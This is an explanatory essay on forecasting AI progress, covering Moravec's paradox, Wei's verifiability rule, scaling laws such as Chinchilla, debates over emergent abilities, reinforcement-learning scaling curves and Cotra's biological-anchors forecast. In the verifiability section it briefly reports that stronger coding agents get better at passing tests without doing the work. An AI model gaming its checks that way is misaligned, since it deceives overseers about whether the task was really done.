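In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Ten years later, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he described human abilities as a landscape and improving computer performance as water slowly flooding it. He placed arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, which the water had just reached, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within another 50 years, or by about 2048.

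Moravec's explanation was that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has made them extremely good at it. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people find it hard because they aren't very good at it yet. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, accepts part of this but points out that basic communication is old too, and computers communicate with one another far faster than people do. He therefore calls a skill hard for machines only if it is old and doing it better brought a large advantage in survival or reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communicating well is of little use to an animal whose companions communicate badly, so selection for it was weaker.

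This also gives Erdil a way to guess how hard a task is without knowing its evolutionary history. People vary little in the skills that have been under the strongest selection, so low variation suggests that a task is hard. Nobody has a metabolism ten times more efficient than other people's, but one mathematician may easily be ten times as productive as another. People judge a task hard when the best performers are far ahead of everyone else, so they rank chess above language and language above controlling their muscles. Erdil thinks the true order is the reverse. He admits that the test doesn't always work. In tennis, for example, the best players are far better than the average one, which suggests an easy task, but a robot would still need to run and swing a racket.

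Erdil's 2025 essay uses evolution as part of a wider argument about tasks that AI cannot yet do at all, where there is no trend to extend. The forecaster asks what the brain needed to learn the task and which of those things developers already have. He estimates that developers can match the computation a brain performs in 30 years, about 10²⁴ operations, and for most tasks can also match the amount of data a person sees. But they lack a learning method as good as the brain's. AI should therefore learn a task early if it can get much more data than a person ever sees and if evolution has not given people an especially good method for the task. Erdil also considers the resources needed to find out whether an attempt succeeded, which provides the reward signal.

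In December 2024 Erdil used this reasoning to list what AI would automate earlier and later. The early group included abstract work in mathematics and science, software engineering, novels, music, digital art, and the parts of senior management that people can do remotely. The late group included car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. He thought scientific skill made a job more exposed to language models, because scientific reasoning is too recent for evolution to have optimised it, though some economists had treated that skill as protection.

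Arvind Narayanan, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), objects that nobody has tested the paradox and that the evidence for it depends on which tasks people choose to discuss. Suppose there are 100 tasks, with 25 in each of four groups: easy for both people and machines, hard for both, easy only for people, and easy only for machines. Knowing that a task is easy for people then gives no information about whether it is easy for machines. But researchers seldom discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Without those 50, every remaining task is easy for one side and hard for the other, so the paradox appears to be a general law. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* similarly concludes that human and machine difficulty are unrelated rather than opposite.

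Narayanan also gives a good counterexample from computer vision, which people cited as proof of Moravec's paradox until deep learning transformed the field around 2012. Researchers had worked out most of the necessary ideas in the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared, but needed faster chips. Narayanan warns that robotics could change just as suddenly, so people who feel safe because robots are clumsy may be wrong.

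Narayanan's objection is strong against the paradox as a claim about all tasks, but weaker against Erdil's list, because Erdil named his tasks before he knew what would happen to them. Narayanan's view that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth has held up badly in mathematics since he published it in January 2026. He could reply that mathematics is a closed domain with fixed rules, and that his view was mostly about open domains such as law. He suggests that the lack of a fast, accurate way to grade millions of legal arguments may be holding AI back in law.

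### The verifiability rule

Jason Wei proposed a similar rule six months earlier in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). He holds that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. This is because of how reinforcement learning works.

When a language model learns from text, the right answer, the next word, is already on the page. In reinforcement learning the model makes its own attempts and a checker gives each one a score, called the reward. One common version goes like this:

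1. The model writes 16 solutions to the same problem, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. A program compares each final answer with an answer key and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program subtracts the average reward from each one. If four solutions out of 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so each right solution gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.
4. The program adjusts the weights so that the words in the right solutions become a little more likely and the words in the wrong ones a little less.
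5. It repeats this with many thousands of other problems.

The model can learn without being shown how to solve problems, but it has to succeed sometimes. If all 16 solutions are wrong, every reward equals the average and the weights don't change. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries will get at least one of 16 right only 1.6% of the time. Developers therefore look for problems the model can just barely solve, or give partial credit.

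Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on, each corresponding to part of this procedure. People must agree on what a good solution is, or the reward has no clear meaning. Checking a solution must take seconds, and the developer must be able to check many at once, because training needs so many attempts. The reward must track quality closely, or the model will learn the wrong thing. It also helps if the checker can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them, because a model that always fails can still learn which of its failures were better.

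Some tasks have these properties naturally. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. Other tasks need preparation, such as an answer key for a mathematics contest or tests for a piece of code. For some tasks, checking takes as much work as solving, or more. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers more or less means adding them again, and a person can invent a diet in seconds but needs years to find out whether it is healthy.

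Economists had noticed the same condition earlier but explained it differently. Erdil quotes Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who wrote in 2013 that computers do well when the criteria for success are quantifiable, because a programmer has to specify what the machine should do in every case. Deep learning removed the need for such instructions, but success still has to be measurable because the measurement now supplies the reward.

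Wei's main evidence is that most proposed benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because there are few hard-to-check benchmarks to compare with. Wei also notes that such benchmarks would struggle to become popular, which is an example of Narayanan's selection problem.

The rule also has exceptions. A one-line program can check, reliably and any number of times, whether a string of 31 digits has an odd number of ones, yet Sutskever's network never learned to do it. A current model could write that program. Easy checking helps little if the learner has no way to get started. A check can also become less reliable as a model improves. According to *The Verification Horizon and the Anchor That Doesn't Move* (2026), a commentary on a paper by Alibaba's Qwen team, no fixed reward stays effective forever, because a better coding agent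 also gets better at passing the tests without doing the work.

### Six tasks on which the rules disagree

| Task | Speed rule | Moravec's paradox | Verifiability rule | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying ten-digit numbers | Late, since it takes people minutes | First | Early | Computers did this in the 1950s |
| Recognising objects in photographs | Early | Late | Early, once people have labelled the photographs | Breakthrough around 2012 |
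| Driving | Early, if each judgement counts separately | Late | Unclear, since crashes are obvious but rare | Driverless cars in use on public roads |
| Folding laundry | Early | Late | Unclear, since results are easy to see but attempts are slow | Home robots still in development at the start of 2026 |
| Olympiad mathematics problems | Late, at about 90 minutes each | Early | Early | Gold-medal standard in 2025 |
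| Planning a wedding | Late, since it takes weeks | Unclear, since planning is a recent skill and handling relatives an old one | Late | Chatbots draft plans easily, but carrying one out is another matter |

Moravec's paradox holds for multiplication, although the speed rule was meant only for neural networks. Computers could multiply early because programmers could write down the procedure. Language models had to learn it from examples, and they still made arithmetic mistakes about 70 years later.

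Computers became good at recognising objects in photographs about 13 years before they reached gold-medal performance on olympiad problems. This order fits the speed rule and is the opposite of what Moravec's paradox predicts. The verifiability rule doesn't predict which of the two would come first, because developers had answer keys for both. Moravec's paradox did hold for chess, since a computer beat Kasparov in 1997, long before any computer was good at recognising cats.

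The one-second rule was most misleading about driving. Ng's example, deciding whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, does take less than a second, but a journey requires thousands of such judgements in a row. A car that makes one judgement a second and gets 99.99% of them right will make a mistake about every 2.8 hours. In January 2026 Narayanan described driverless cars as already on the road and much safer than human drivers, but the self-driving car company Waymo had begun testing on public roads more than 15 years earlier. Moravec's paradox was more useful here because it gave a reason to expect a long wait.

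It has also been right about laundry so far. Each movement in folding a shirt takes a person a fraction of a second, and a camera can show whether the result is neat, so the speed rule and a careless reading of Wei's rule both predict that folding will be automated early. But every attempt happens in real time. A robot that folds one shirt a minute, day and night, needs almost two years to make a million attempts, while a model can make a million attempts at a mathematics problem very quickly if the developer rents enough chips. A hundred robots could fold a million shirts in a week, so the obstacle is cost, which could fall if robots become cheap. The shirts would also have to vary as much as they do in people's homes.

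Olympiad problems and wedding planning show that the order in which AI masters tasks can be very different from the order of how long they take people. Ngo's "couple of years" for exam-length tasks was about right for the olympiad. But AI then proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and on his scale planning a wedding, which takes a few weeks of work, should have come well before that. In 2023 Ngo named spending a month planning an event as something a college graduate could do and AI could not. Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a podcast with Erdil, still treats common sense and acting independently as hard for AI. The verifiability rule offers a simple explanation. A computer can check every line of a proof written in a formal language, but a wedding happens only once, months after the important decisions, and the couple and their parents may disagree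 about how well it went.

Of the three rules, verifiability fits these cases best, but it had the easiest test. Wei published it in July 2025, the same month that AI reached gold-medal standard at the olympiad, so only later events can test it as a forecast. The proofs of 2026 count as a success. Erdil's older list has also done well, since AI has progressed faster in mathematics and software than in plumbing and surgery. But both rules predict that order, and because mathematics is both recent in evolutionary terms and easy to check, AI's progress there can't show which property mattered.

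Novel writing and senior management would be better tests of Erdil's rule against Wei's. Erdil put both in his early group because they are recent skills in which people differ enormously. Wei's rule implies they will come late, because no program can quickly tell a good novel or a good strategy from a bad one. Erdil's explanation will gain support if AI masters them soon after mathematics, and Wei's will if that takes many more years.

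## Predicting performance from training compute

Unlike rules about the order of tasks, scaling laws give numerical predictions, at least for loss. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to a series of small training runs and then use to predict the result of a larger one. This is useful to developers, who can usually afford only one training run at the largest size.

### The power law of 2020

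Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. When they plotted loss against training compute with both axes logarithmic, the best results fell close to a straight line. A straight line on such a graph is a power law:

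L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant that depends on how the text is split into tokens. The formula assumes that the model is the best size for its compute and has as much text as it needs. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11%. A loss of 3.00 would fall to 2.67 after one tenfold increase and to 2.38 after two. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute.

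Similar laws held for model size and data when nothing else was in short supply. Doubling the number of weights cut the loss by about 5%, and doubling the text cut it by about 6%. The shape of the network mattered much less. A network with six layers had a loss within 3% of that of a network with 48 layers and about as many weights. This makes the rule attractive to forecasters, who can predict the loss of a future transformer without knowing much about its design.

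Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend flattening at the largest amounts of compute they tested, but noted that it would have to flatten before the loss reached zero. Text is never fully predictable. For example, even a perfect model can't be certain what comes after "my favourite colour is".

### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built this floor into the formula. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted

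L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade model size against text.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in 2022 | Corrected value, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | Loss that a perfect predictor would still have | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | Size of the penalty for having too few weights | 406.4 | 482.0 |
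| α | How fast that penalty shrinks as weights are added | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| B | Size of the penalty for having too little text | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | How fast that penalty shrinks as text is added | 0.28 | 0.366 |

Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and text should each grow by about 3.2 times. They traced the disagreement partly to the earlier training runs, which had all used the same schedule for shrinking the adjustments to the weights. That schedule made short runs look worse than they needed to be.

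Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their advice by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as DeepMind's Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. In the corrected formula, Gopher's penalties are 0.050 for size and 0.132 for text, and Chinchilla's are 0.081 and 0.075. The predicted loss is therefore 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Despite the small difference in predicted loss, Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven points above Gopher.

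Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling*, using the results of 240 runs that they recovered from the colours of the dots in a published graph. The original formula fitted these results badly because Hoffmann and colleagues had made two mistakes. They had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made their fitting program stop too early, and they had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the text penalty by about 13% for a typical run. The original formula implied about 70 tokens per weight, whereas the corrected one implies about 20, the ratio that DeepMind had used for Chinchilla.

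Because of the floor, ten times Chinchilla's compute would cut the loss by less than 3%, from 1.97 to 1.92, compared with 11% under the 2020 law. The two penalties would shrink by a third, but at Chinchilla's scale they are already only a small part of the loss.

Versions of the formula that fit the same training runs equally well can give very different compute forecasts. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and searched for versions that fitted at least as well as the one the standard procedure returns. When they extended these versions to 300 times the largest run, the compute required to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. The versions disagree much less about the loss itself, because where the curve is nearly flat, a small difference in loss corresponds to a huge difference in compute.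 But a forecaster who wants to know when a model will reach a given loss needs the compute figure. If compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of 14 is about 20 months of growth and a factor of 146 is about three years.

### The GPT-4 prediction

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known scaling-law prediction made in advance. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on the company's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. It based the prediction on models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, using a power law that levels off at a minimum loss. On the published graph, GPT-4's actual loss falls on the predicted curve.

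OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. A small model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts will probably score zero if it gets one attempt, so OpenAI estimated each model's pass rate on each problem from many attempts. It then took the negative logarithm of each pass rate, as in the calculation of loss. The average over a group of problems fell roughly as a power law in compute.

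OpenAI recorded its predictions of GPT-4's performance before training ended, for six groups of problems sorted by difficulty. It published the graph for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. Predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4 are good evidence because it made them in advance and extrapolated over a very large range of compute. However, it published neither the data behind its graphs nor GPT-4's training compute, so outsiders can judge the errors only by eye. It also left out the 15 hardest problems. The method requires every small model to solve a problem at least once, so it can't be used on problems that small models never solve, which are the ones a forecaster would most like to know about.

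Hindsight Neglect, another task that went against its trend, came from a competition to find tasks where larger models do worse. OpenAI's earlier models had scored lower as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the decline, so extrapolating from the earlier scores would have wrongly predicted a further drop.

### From loss to skill

A model's loss is easier to forecast than its skill because loss averages over a vast number of predictions, and a slight improvement in any of them lowers it. A benchmark score usually comes from a few hundred or a few thousand answers, each marked right or wrong.

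Suppose a model has to write the five-digit answer to an addition problem and has the same chance of getting each digit right. As that chance rises from 40% to 60%, 80% and 95%, the share of completely correct answers rises from 1% to 8%, 33% and 77%. Steady improvement on individual digits therefore produces a score that barely changes at first and then rises quickly.

Multiple-choice questions add a further problem, which *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces to the probability that models put on the wrong options. A larger model might raise the probability of the right option from 20% to 30% and still answer incorrectly, because it also raises a wrong option from 25% to 40%. To predict the score, a forecaster has to predict how the probabilities of all the options will change.

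In 2022 Alyssa Vance tried to predict gains on individual tasks directly. For *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, she collected published scores for families of models in several sizes. She found that a task's gain from the small model to the medium one was a poor predictor of its gain from the medium one to the large one. She had reasoned that if some tasks are easy for these models and others hard, the same tasks should improve most at both steps. For Google's PaLM, the gains from 8 to 62 billion weights explained only 4% of the variation in the gains from 62 to 540 billion. For Gopher she found no relationship, and converting the scores to log-odds made no difference.

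Readers replied that her data were too noisy to show one. Many of the tasks had only about 100 questions, and the smaller models did little better than guessing on MMLU. One reader added that comparing two models on many tasks still counts as only one comparison.

Vance answered that noise alone should produce a negative correlation, not zero. If the true scores on a task are 30%, 40% and 50%, and the medium model gets 45% by luck, the gains are 15 points and then 5 instead of 10 and 10, so a large gain is followed by a small one. Another reader pointed out that a real positive relationship could offset this effect. Vance had considered that and thought the two were unlikely to cancel every time.

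Another suggestion was that performance on each task follows its own S-curve, and that a single increase in model size often covers most of the rise. If performance on a task has just jumped, it then has little room left to improve, while a task with flat performance may be about to see a jump. This would explain the lack of correlation, but it wouldn't help anyone outside the laboratories predict which task will improve sharply next.

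### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. On one arithmetic test, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then improved sharply. On a test of the meaning of words in context, neither GPT-3 nor Chinchilla did better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause, but PaLM later succeeded with about five times Chinchilla's training compute and no major redesign.

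A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came mainly from the way researchers scored the answers, as in the five-digit sum above. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong digits instead of wrong sums, the same answers from the GPT-3 models showed steady improvement. When they made the tests much larger, even the smallest models got the whole answer right more often than chance.

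Wei and colleagues had already considered whether all-or-nothing scoring explained the jumps. On six BIG-Bench tasks, loss improved while the scores were still flat. They thought the explanation incomplete, because some classification tasks also showed jumps and the smooth loss curve didn't predict the scale at which the score would jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues plotted scores against loss instead of model size. Some abilities appeared only once the loss fell below a threshold, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, which are hard to attribute to all-or-nothing scoring.

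The mirage argument probably explains most of the original examples, but not all. As with Amodei's addition problems, it mainly helps developers, who can see a model's probabilities, and not people who see only published scores. The smooth measure also isn't always the one that matters, since a sum with four of its five digits correct is still wrong.

Researchers have tried to make the warning signs easier to detect. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one scoring method that detects very small improvements and another approach that uses simpler tasks whose results correlate with the later ability. It also reports a finding that emergent abilities are harder to predict than others but still somewhat predictable.

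### Owen's test

David Owen of Epoch AI studied predictability with many more models than Vance had used. He published his paper in 2024, but Epoch AI had already set out the results in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023). His data covered 36 model sizes from 11 designs, spanning five orders of magnitude in compute. Owen first used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss from its size and amount of training text. He then fitted an S-curve relating loss to benchmark score, using only the weaker models, and checked its predictions against the stronger ones.

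His predictions of overall scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, were off by an average of six percentage points across a tenfold increase in compute. Errors grew as he predicted further ahead. Single tasks were harder to predict, though his predictions still beat a simple baseline. The error was below 10% for more than half of the tasks, but a few predictions were far off, particularly for tasks scored by multiple choice.

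This largely settles the disagreement over Vance's result. Her correlations were near zero because two or three models and one task at a time provide very little information. A trend becomes visible with dozens of models and an average over many tasks. But the method works only after scores have started to rise, and even then its forecasts span a wide range. In 2023, the fitted curve predicted human-level performance on BIG-Bench, defined as 80%, at about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, with a 90% chance of reaching it by 5 × 10²⁶. At recent growth rates, training compute would take about 16 months to grow from the first figure to the second.

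In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) also predicted scores in two steps, because they found that the usual power laws for loss could not accurately model scores on individual tasks. Both studies dealt with models whose abilities came mostly from pre-training, but a reasoning model's score depends heavily on what happens after pre-training.

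### Reinforcement learning

Two months before Patel complained that nobody had published a well-fitted trend for reinforcement learning, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, had fitted one to the results of more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics chip). With the symbols renamed to avoid confusion with the Chinchilla formula, their curve is

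R = S + (T − S) / (1 + (M / C)^k)

R is the share of problems the model solves, S is the share it solved before this training, and T is the ceiling it approaches. C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and k sets how steep the curve is. This is the S-curve used for benchmark scores, except that it uses the logarithm of compute instead of capability and its ceiling can be lower than 100%.

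Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems, fitted the curve to results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. The later results followed the extended curve closely. So did those of a larger model, whose curve they extended from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours.

These are much easier tests than the GPT-4 prediction, because they extend the curve by a factor of two or three instead of a thousand or more. Suppose a model starts at 30%, has a ceiling of 61%, makes half its gain by 5,000 GPU-hours and has a steepness of 1. It would reach 58.2% after 50,000 GPU-hours and 59.5% after 100,000, so a forecast of no change between those two points would miss by only about 1.3 percentage points.

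The ceiling also applies only to the training recipe used. Computing the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some recipes that looked better in short runs fell behind in long ones, and researchers could often see this early from the fitted curves. Starting from a better model also helped. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the larger model overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

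It isn't clear that an S-curve is the right shape. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both an S-curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to the same training runs, and both described the data well. It also fitted both curves to the first 200 training steps and extended them to step 350, with similar results. The choice matters a great deal over a large enough range of compute, because an S-curve levels off while a straight line eventually passes 100%.

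Amodei claims that reinforcement learning scales just as pre-training did, which goes well beyond what these curves show. He also told Patel that Anthropic already sees substantial generalisation from tasks that a computer can check to tasks that it can't. But if Patel's objection about practice environments is right, the laboratories may be scaling the wrong thing.

The published curves are not enough to decide between them. Khatri and colleagues tested performance on 1,000 problems held out from their training collection. Scores also rose on a separate contest, but both sets of problems were mathematics. For a fixed model, recipe and type of problem, early results do seem to predict later ones, so a limited version of the rule carries over. Showing that the same holds for novels or business strategy would require curves measured on those tasks, and Amodei offered none publicly.

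Forecasters also need to allow for how little compute reinforcement learning used at first. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used 100,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for its R1-Zero model, or 3.75% of the compute for pre-training. They also report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its reasoning model o1 and the next, o3. A developer starting from DeepSeek's ratio could increase reinforcement learning compute 27-fold before it equalled pre-training compute, which is less than two tenfold increases. After that, it can keep growing at the same pace only if total training compute does too. A trend line through the scores of the first reasoning models therefore includes the effect of a rapid increase in compute that developers can't sustain for long.

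## Comparing computers with the brain

A scaling law relates compute to loss, but it doesn't show how much compute human-level AI would need. An older rule estimates that amount from biology. It predicts that human-level AI will arrive at about the time developers have enough computation to match a human brain, or to train a program that does. The two versions of the rule can give very different dates, because training a network takes far more arithmetic than running it.

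### Moravec and Kurzweil

Hans Moravec spent decades estimating the brain's computing power. In 1998 he started from the retina, which detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second. A robot-vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain.

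Hans Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing speed against Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, which ran at about a thirtieth of that speed. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is loose because a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded plausible too.

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, described how his forecasts had changed:

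| When he made it | Brain's operations per second | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, built with an Apollo-sized effort | Mid-1980s |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with the effort that goes into weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

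The estimate for the brain rose a hundredfold, but this explains only a small part of the delay. If computers double in power every 18 months, a hundredfold increase takes ten years. He also lowered the amount he expected anyone to pay from a few billion dollars to $1,000. This had a larger effect, because a factor of a few million takes more than 30 years of doublings.

Hans Moravec argued in 1998 that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when hiring a person cost so much less. In the same paper, he noted that what one robot learns can be copied to other machines, which is why companies now find it worthwhile to spend enormous sums training a single model.

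Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, reached similar dates. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), each predicted in about 2000 that human-level AI would arrive in the late 2020s.

Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. By the mid-2020s, graphics cards costing one or two thousand dollars could do roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second. But training GPT-3 in 2020 took at least 10²³ operations, which would take such a card more than 30 years. The arrival of cheap machines with brain-like speed was therefore a poor guide to when anyone could build human-level AI.

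### Cotra's estimate of the compute required

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, based her forecast on training instead. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates when a developer could afford to train a transformative model, meaning one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

She put the brain at about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Because engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than nature's, she assumed that the model would need ten times as many. For most of her estimates she then used a formula that, slightly simplified, is

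training compute = F × H × N

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience, which is 10¹⁶ here. H is the effective horizon, the number of seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback within about a second, while one that learns to run a company might not get it for months. N is the number of horizon-length stretches of experience that training requires, which grows with the number of weights. With a horizon of 32 seconds and about 30 trillion stretches, the formula gives 10¹⁶ × 32 × 3 × 10¹³, or about 10³¹ operations.

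Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty, so she used three values for it. She added three other comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, and gave each estimate a probability:

| Anchor | Basis | Median compute required | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain's speed, feedback after about half a minute | 10³¹ | 20% |
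| Genome | Brain's speed, as many weights as the genome has bytes, feedback after about five years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain's speed, feedback after about nine hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain's speed, feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution used | Not estimated | 10% |

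The lifetime anchor starts from 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or 10²⁴ operations in total. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because networks need far more experience than people do. GPT-3 was trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes. She then largely ruled out amounts that companies could already afford in 2020, since somebody would probably have built such a model by then if those amounts were enough, which raised the median to 10²⁸.

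For the evolution anchor, she assumed that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode worm, 10,000 operations a second. With 10²¹ ancestors alive at any time for 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is 10⁴¹ operations.

### From compute to a date

All these figures assume 2020 training methods. Better methods reach the same result with fewer operations, so forecasters multiply physical compute by the gain in efficiency and call the product effective compute. In Open Philanthropy's example, one operation with 2025 software might achieve as much as ten with 2020 software.

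According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra assumed that from 2025 onwards the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, and better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years. These trends multiply effective compute by about 1.3, 1.4 and 1.3 a year respectively, or about 2.4 combined.

The date then follows from a division. Suppose that a transformative model needs 10³⁵ operations and that the largest affordable run in 2025 is 10²⁷. Developers are short by a factor of 10⁸, and

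years = log(10⁸) / log(2.4) = 8 / 0.38 = 21

so the model becomes affordable in 2046. If it needs ten times as much compute, the date moves back by less than three years. If effective compute grows threefold a year instead of 2.4-fold, the date moves forward by four years, to 2042, and fivefold growth gives 2036.

Cotra's full calculation used the whole range of anchors and gave a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050. It put the chance of transformative AI at about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median is later than in the simplified version partly because her growth rates eventually slow down. For example, she capped spending at 1% of the largest economy's output.

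### Which numbers were wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Scott Alexander found the forecast's premises largely right. AI improved mainly through more compute, companies built the giant data centres the forecast required, and better methods acted roughly like a multiplier on compute. But he thought the headline date was about 20 years too late.

That verdict compares one forecast with newer ones, because nobody yet knows when transformative AI will arrive. Alexander put current opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s, and Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022. The growth rates are easier to check because researchers have measured them.

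Most of the measurements in Alexander's review come from a 2025 report card by John Crox on Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model. Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. Crox compared the growth rates in both models with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and with companies' plans for the next few years.

| Yearly multiple | Cotra's forecast | Crox's figure | Crox's figure divided by forecast |
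|---|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | 1.9 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Effective compute | 2.4 | 10.7 | 4.4 |

Alexander mostly blames algorithmic efficiency, which Cotra expected to grow 30% a year but which grew 200% a year. Epoch AI likewise finds that the compute needed to develop a model of a given capability falls about threefold each year. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this part of her forecast than on any other. Her main source covered six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019. In that period, the compute needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 model that began the deep learning boom, fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months.

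That is a gain of 68% a year, and Cotra deliberately set her forecast well below this evidence. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a narrow test like image recognition but cannot yet do so on a transformative model, which might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Later research gave a reason to adjust the forecast upward instead. Measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks, and it is slower on easy ones, which by then included matching AlexNet, because researchers have already found most of the savings.

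In the simplified calculation, each correction takes several years off the date:

| Growth rates used | Yearly multiple | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2.4 | 2046 |
| Algorithmic efficiency at the rate in her main source | 3.1 | 2041 |
| Algorithmic efficiency at Crox's figure | 5.6 | 2036 |
| Physical compute at Crox's figure as well | 10.7 | 2033 |

Efficiency therefore accounts for ten of the 13 years if it is corrected first, but only about four if physical compute is corrected first, so the error in physical compute matters nearly as much. Alexander considers Cotra's forecasts of prices and spending fairly close, and notes that she left out a third factor, developers' willingness to run training for longer.

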